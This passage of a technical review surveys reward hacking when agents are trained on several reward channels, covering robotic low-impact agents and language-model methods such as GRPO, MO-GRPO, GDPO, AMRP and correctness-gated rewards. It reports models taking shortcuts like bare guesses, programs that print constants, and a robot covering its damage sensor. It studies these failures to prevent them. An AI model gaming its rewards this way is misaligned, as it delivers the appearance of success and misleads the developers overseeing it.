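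AUP does not correct a faulty task reward. If pebbles trigger the food sensor, an AUP robot will still collect pebbles, as long as doing so leaves its other options mostly unchanged. The benefit is that the robot's surroundings will still be intact when the engineer fixes the sensor.

### Protecting the worst-served channel

AUP subtracts its penalty from the task reward. An engineer could instead keep the task and the agent's impact on separate channels and combine them with a rule that doesn't let success on one make up for failure on the other. Vamplew and colleagues examined several non-linear rules in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021).

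Their measure of impact is potential-based, which means the penalty for a step depends on the change in a score attached to each state. If the score counts objects out of place, moving a box adds 1 point to the penalty, and putting it back removes that point. Without discounting, the total penalty depends only on the first and last states, so the agent receives no net penalty for moving a box temporarily but keeps the full penalty for breaking a vase. A strict limit on this channel could still fail if the impact head is inaccurate, as the tests of thresholds on the submarine benchmark showed.

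Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest that agents with one task objective and one safety objective are a simple case of a broader design, in which agents balance many values. Their soft maximin approach gives more influence to whichever channel is doing worst without ignoring the others. A simple rule with this property scores a plan by

$$u = -\sum_i e^{-x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the plan's total on channel $i$. Suppose the foraging robot can collect pebbles, which gives readings of 20 for food and 1 for charge, or find real food, which gives 6 and 5. A plain sum favours the pebbles by 21 to 11. The soft rule scores the pebbles at −0.37 and the real food at −0.01, so the robot looks for real food.

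The rule helps here only because the robot is short of charge. If its readings were 1 for food and 5 for charge, raising the food reading would be its most urgent task, and pebbles would be a quick way to do it. A food sensor stuck at 0 also causes trouble, because ordinary maximin then gives every plan with a positive charge a score of 0, so the robot has no reason to recharge further. The soft rule still favours more charge.

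Another way to limit exploitation is a homeostatic reward, which penalises readings both below and above a target. With a target of 10, a robot gains nothing by pushing its food reading to 50, but it can still reach 10 using only pebbles. Dulberg and colleagues' test with one stuck need can't show which way of combining such rewards is more robust, because their two agents had different reward formulas.

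### Does each new channel add a weakness?

Every new channel needs a measurement, which the agent may find a way to exploit. If each of ten sensors has an independent 5% chance of an exploitable fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 40%. When the agent adds up its channels, a single fault may let it gain enough reward on one channel to outweigh all the others.

Rules that protect the worst-served channel reduce what an agent gains from a sensor that reads too high, but they help less when a sensor fails to detect harm. If the robot can cover its damage sensor, the damage channel will read zero and satisfy any limit the engineer sets. A second damage sensor might reveal this, but only if the robot can't cover both and the engineer compares them.

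Small simulated worlds are useful here because the experimenter can hide the true outcome from the agent and still measure it exactly. If an agent puts the vase back on the belt, its penalty has a flaw that a more realistic world wouldn't remove. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because each of the AUP gridworlds was built around one side effect, and SafeLife's score counted damage to one kind of cell. The AUP agents also had accurate sensors, and Everitt and colleagues' agents had a single reward with one corrupt tile. None of these experiments shows how the risk changes as an agent gains more channels, some of them faulty.

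A direct test would give several agents the same ten sensors, corrupt a growing number of them, and compare the true outcomes under a sum, a median and a soft maximin rule. The agents would have to train for a long time, because a test that ended too soon could make a dangerous channel look harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

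## Multiple rewards and reward hacking in language model training

Developers of language models often train with several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and another for a short one. They usually add the scores together, which lets a model raise its total by giving short, wrong answers. Normalising each reward separately does not reliably prevent this. In recent experiments, giving the minor reward only to correct responses worked better, but this requires knowing which reward matters most.

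### How several rewards enter training

A language model normally receives its reward after it completes a response to a prompt. Some rewards come from simple programs that check the answer to a maths problem, run tests on code or measure the response's length. Others come from a reward model, or from a second language model that grades the response against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

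Some reward models rate several attributes separately. ArmoRM, for example, scores helpfulness, correctness and coherence, among other qualities, and the HelpSteer2 dataset contains ratings of this kind. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that uses those three ArmoRM scores as rewards for training on HelpSteer2.

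Language model training with separate rewards rarely uses separate value heads. ArmoRM's outputs resemble value heads, but they rate a finished response, while a value head predicts the reward for a response that the model is still writing.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking partly to the compression of complex goals into simple scores. If a sound proof and a made-up one get the same score, training pushes the model towards whichever is easier to write. Several rewards can distinguish such responses, but adding the rewards together can hide the difference again, as it did with the robot's food and damage.

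### Training without a value head

PPO, the algorithm that most of the robotics engineers used, needs a critic, which for a language model can be a second network of the same size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and the advantage of response $j$ depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

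$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely.

A developer who uses GRPO with five rewards therefore has five reward channels but no value heads, so there are no forecasts to inspect and no stored values to reweight after training. The developer can only choose how to combine the scores. Developers who want an adjustable balance can merge separately trained models instead.

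### Normalising each reward

Under GRPO, rewards that vary more have more influence on training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, with large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$. The correlations are then about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, much as robotics engineers normalise the advantages from separate critics. In this example, both correlations become $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

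Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a model from the Llama family learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its outputs, written in English, scored 0.99 for readability. Over the whole test set, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% after training with MO-GRPO. This is good evidence that a difference in scale can cause hacking. However, MO-GRPO raised readability only to 0.69 and accuracy only to 0.66, so its main benefit was avoiding the damage done by GRPO.

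*GDPO* identifies another way in which GRPO loses information. Suppose a model writes two responses, and the first earns nothing. GRPO gives the second the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the second response's advantage is twice as large if it earned both. It then normalises the totals over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which now covers both methods, explains that the rest of the update is the same as GRPO's. With rewards for accuracy and short responses, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and kept more responses short.

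Normalising each reward separately still doesn't give correctness more weight than brevity. Suppose two responses are correct and long, and a third is wrong and short. Each has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. *GDPO* cites a group with this pattern of rewards as one where its method would produce non-zero advantages. But the normalised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) for correctness and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for brevity, which cancel unless the two rewards are weighted unequally.

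*GDPO* reports that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often pursues the easier one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. The paper recommends giving the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold.

### Other uses of separate rewards

Developers can also separate a reward to discard part of it. Reward models often overrate long responses, so language models learn to pad their answers. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two heads on the usual human comparisons, using an objective that steers information about length into one head and quality into the other. The language model is then trained on the quality head alone. *ODIN* reports better trade-offs between quality and length than earlier methods, even when those methods used more computation to search for good settings. This advantage held for two learning algorithms.

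ODIN has an easier job than HARVE, because anyone can measure length, while the flaws that HARVE targeted were hard to separate from style.

An ensemble also uses several reward models, but all of them are meant to measure the same thing. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that ensembles reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. If five reward models learn from judges who favour confident answers, all five may overrate confidence, and averaging their scores will not correct the error. An ensemble is more useful against errors that only one member makes.

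Another alternative to a weighted sum is to set a constraint on each reward. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) proposed this to keep language models from over-optimising their reward models. An adapted version of their method later did badly in Li and colleagues' tests.

Separate value heads do appear in recent work on image generation. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) treat each step as an action and train a critic, with one value head per reward, to predict the final reward from the unfinished image. When they trained only on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for in the right arrangement, the model produced the right objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding a reward based on human preferences led to richer scenes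 and made this reward hacking start later and become less severe. After enough training, the model could still fall back on such shortcuts, so the researchers recommend stopping early. A penalty for moving away from the original model also slowed the hacking, but the images had similar faults once the reward reached the same level.

The experiment compares one reward with two, so it is evidence for adding a reward, not for separating the value heads. Liang and colleagues do report that a single shared head consistently slowed training. In a test with three rewards on the larger of their two image models, separate heads scored 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.77 for GRPO, but slightly lower than GRPO on the other two rewards. Because all three scores were training rewards, they can't show which method hacked less.

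### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan and colleagues found that just adding reasonable rewards together can cause hacking. They trained a language model on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by about 0.70, more than four times the fall in accuracy.

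Adding separate rewards together can cause what has been called aggregation-induced reward hacking. If an answer earns one point each for being correct, short and tidy, a short, tidy, wrong answer scores 2, whereas a correct answer that breaks the other two rules scores only 1. An answer that satisfies all three scores 3, so the best possible policy under the sum is still the one the developers want, but the model gets stuck before it finds that policy.

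GRPO can learn about accuracy only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If every response has a 25.8% chance of being correct, about 9% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. When the chance falls to 9.0%, this rises to 47%. As the model relies more on the shortcut, it therefore has fewer groups from which it can learn to answer correctly.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. The weight on channel $i$, out of $K$ channels, is

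$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}, \qquad S_i = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the channel's recent average and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the averages. $S_i$ is therefore large for a channel that lags behind the others. $V_i$ is larger when a channel's reward is unstable, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving or is getting worse.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 and the other two rewards average 0.95. If $V$ and $P$ are the same for all three channels, the weights become about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. The short wrong answer now scores 0.4, while the correct but untidy one scores 2.6.

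The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, averaged over three sets of maths problems. Each score is out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, AMRP | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
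| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO, AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

With equal weights, all three algorithms left the model worse at maths than before training. GDPO did far less harm than GRPO, which supports the claim behind GDPO that normalising each reward helps. AMRP raised accuracy under every algorithm.

In the GRPO runs, equal weights gave a higher average across the three scores than AMRP did, at 75.4 against 66.7. AMRP is the better method only if accuracy matters more than format and length. However, its formula treats the three alike, and it favoured accuracy in these runs because accuracy was behind.

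A fixed preference for accuracy helped much less. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, the model reached an accuracy of only 45.9. Those weights give the short wrong answer and the correct untidy one the same score, 1.5. AMRP with the same preference reached 60.2, no better than AMRP without it.

AMRP also improved answers that had to cite their sources. The gains were small when the rewards were ArmoRM's ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, because those ratings tended to rise together and equal weights already worked well. ArmoRM also scored the final responses, so that test is weaker evidence of real improvement.

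### When a sum prefers the shortcut

In Yuan and colleagues' example, the model could have earned a higher total reward by solving the problems. Li and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which the shortcut earns the higher total on average. In their analysis, a language model can take a shortcut, work through the problem, or fail at everything. They describe the task with two probabilities. Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response is both correct and brief. The success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that working through the problem gives a correct answer in the remaining cases.

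With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the shortcut always gives a brief answer, which is correct 10% of the time. Working through the problem gives a correct brief answer 10% of the time, a correct long answer $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time, and a wrong long answer the remaining 9% of the time.

| Outcome | Shortcut | Working it through | Averaged reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
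| Correct only | 0% | 81% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brief only | 90% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the average of the two scores, the shortcut earns $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ and working it through earns $0.1 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, so training favours the shortcut.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers want. Li and colleagues assume a true reward that weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The shortcut is worth $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. Working through the problem produces a correct answer 91% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.83$. If the developers valued brevity as much as correctness, the shortcut would be the right choice.

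The gated reward gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct:

$$r = R_{\text{correct}} \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{brief}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut earns 0.1 and working through the problem still earns 0.505, so the shortcut is no longer the better choice. Brevity is still rewarded, because a correct short answer scores twice as much as a correct long one.

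Li and colleagues prove that training leads to the shortcut under any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably, never lowers the score when a response earns an extra reward, and gives some credit for earning just one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, whatever the starting policy. They also prove that the gated reward, with correctness as the gate, leads the model to work the problem through, provided that doing so sometimes succeeds.

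The proofs cover average updates, not the noisy updates of a real training run, and they show where training ends up but not how long it takes. In one calculation, the policy started with a 45% chance of working through the problem and a 5% chance of taking the shortcut. Under the averaged reward, it first became more likely to work through the problem and then took about 10,000 updates to settle on the shortcut, so a developer who stopped training early would see only the improvement.

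Unsurprisingly, a learner prefers the action with the higher average reward. The first theorem shows that this holds even when honest work has a head start. The model leaves out a strategy that matters in practice, deliberately looking for short, correct solutions. If this strategy always produced short solutions and 80% of them were correct, it would earn 0.9 under the averaged reward, compared with 0.55 for the shortcut.

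### Tests on mathematics and programming

To test this on real language models, Li and colleagues used correctness as the main reward and added a second reward designed for the test. On maths problems, the second reward was for responses under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) or for negative final answers. On programming problems, it was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds. No correct program could run in under 3 milliseconds, but one that exited immediately could. The rewards for negative answers and for programs that exit immediately imitate flaws in a grading system.

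The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the maths problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts. The original model had a pass@4 of 0.076, probably because it often hit the token limit. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, and the limit was 512.

| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Response length (tokens) | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
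|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Average of both | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Constraint on second reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, most methods taught the model to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. Gating lowered pass@4 by 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, but made responses 44% shorter. It also had the highest share of answers that were both correct and brief, 33%, compared with 21% for the average and 12% for correctness alone.

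In one example, a smaller model had to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. It just answered 1 after training on the sum, but worked out the correct answer, 4, in a few lines after training with the gate.

The programming results were similar. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.350 when trained on the average of the correctness reward and a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.595 with the gate. The gated model's programs also ran about 11% faster than those from training on correctness alone. In published examples from the smaller model, the programs written after training on the sum printed a constant without reading their input.

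The gate preserved accuracy less well on two Llama models. With one attempt per problem, both solved 77% of the easier problems chosen for them when trained on correctness alone, but 66% and 63% when trained with the gated brevity reward. Every other method that shortened the responses also reduced accuracy.

Hacking could also begin so late in training that a shorter experiment would have missed it. A larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, was trained on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward. It matched the correctness-only model for most of training, but its accuracy then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for correctness alone.

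### Why the other rules failed

Lowering the weight on brevity should help, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 strongly favour working the problem through in the worked example. But on hard problems, GRPO can cancel the effect of the weights. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two earn the brevity reward. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so those two answers get an advantage of 1.73, the same as they would with a weight of 1. The smaller weight makes a difference only in groups with at least one correct answer.

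Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model that solves fewer problems. At every weight, the model ended up giving almost entirely negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented it.

This suggests the simple alternative of lowering the weight and also not dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, an existing variant of GRPO, leaves out that division. In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, Dr. GRPO favors working the problem through whenever the ratio of the second weight to the first is below $\rho$. But they trained language models with Dr. GRPO only at equal weights, and most of those runs collapsed, so it is unclear how well Dr. GRPO would work with a lower weight.

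The maximin rule uses the smaller of the two rewards. It gives no credit for brevity alone or for a correct but long answer. In the worked example, both strategies earn 0.1, so the rule ranks them equally. A real model can produce a short guess much more easily than a short proof, and a guess is sometimes right.

Li and colleagues adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' method by requiring at least half of the responses to earn the second reward. The weight on that reward rose while the model fell short of this requirement and dropped to zero within about 20 steps once the model met it. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the model did not recover, probably because by then it was writing so few worked solutions that the correctness reward had little to reinforce. Other constraints, such as a minimum level of correctness, might still work. On the Llama models with the brevity reward,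 the same method kept accuracy above 60%.

MO-GRPO corrects differences in scale, but here both rewards were already either 0 or 1. Normalising can even favour the shortcut, because it gives more weight to rare successes. In the worked example, suppose the model almost always works the problem through, so that 91% of its answers are correct and 10% are brief. In a large group, a shortcut response then gains $0.9/0.30 = 3.00$ for brevity and loses an average of $0.81/0.286 = 2.83$ for correctness. Its average advantage is positive, so training makes the shortcut more likely.

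If compatibility rises to 0.2, brief answers are less unusual. The shortcut then gains 2.00 from brevity and loses 2.65 from correctness, so training discourages it. Li and colleagues' first theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, but their calculations for groups of eight also show that MO-GRPO can keep the better strategy when compatibility is high enough. Even then, MO-GRPO can settle on the shortcut if the shortcut is common enough at the start.

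This may explain why separate normalisation helped in some studies and failed in this one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, many correct answers could also meet the format and length rules, whereas few of the correct solutions in Li and colleagues' tests were under 200 tokens or had a negative answer. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, which also normalises the totals over the batch. That extra step does not give correctness priority, so GDPO might well have failed the same way.

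### Choosing which reward comes first

Gating doesn't require separate value heads, because both rewards arrive at the end of a response, and the developer can apply the gate to each response and train on the resulting number. Applying the gate to the outputs of separate value heads would cause the value function interference that Vamplew and colleagues described, because the heads would average over correct long answers and wrong short ones.

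Li and colleagues automate the choice of which reward controls the gate. They train the original model briefly on each reward alone, measure how much its responses change, and pick the reward that changes them least. They reason that hacking usually involves behaviour the original model would almost never produce, such as answering every question with the same negative number. The method selected the correctness reward in every test, and the other reward changed the model between 2.8 and 23 times as much.

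A small change can also mean that a reward is useless. If a model already writes in English, a reward for writing in English gives every response the same score, so training on it changes nothing. Under this method, that reward would control the gate. Every response would pass, and the remaining rewards would again trade off against each other in a sum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

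Adaptive weights carry a related risk. AMRP gives extra weight to rewards that lag behind. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a correct answer 6.8% of the time and a negative one 0.7% of the time, so AMRP might have started by favouring negative answers. Neither team tested AMRP with these rewards, but Yuan and colleagues warn that it doesn't check whether rewards are valid.

Both papers are preprints from the autumn of 2026, and their results need independent replication. Li and colleagues designed their second rewards to allow a shortcut, which makes the cause of each collapse clear but doesn't show how often ordinary combinations of rewards fail. Their method also assumes that one goal takes priority. For a maths problem, that goal is obviously correctness, but a medical chatbot has to be accurate, cautious and understandable, and its developers may not want any one of these to control credit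 for the others.

The gate also does not correct flaws in the main reward. Li and colleagues used the same kind of check to train for correctness and to measure it afterwards. A program that passed the unit tests by exploiting an error in them would receive full credit for correctness, and more reward if it ran quickly.
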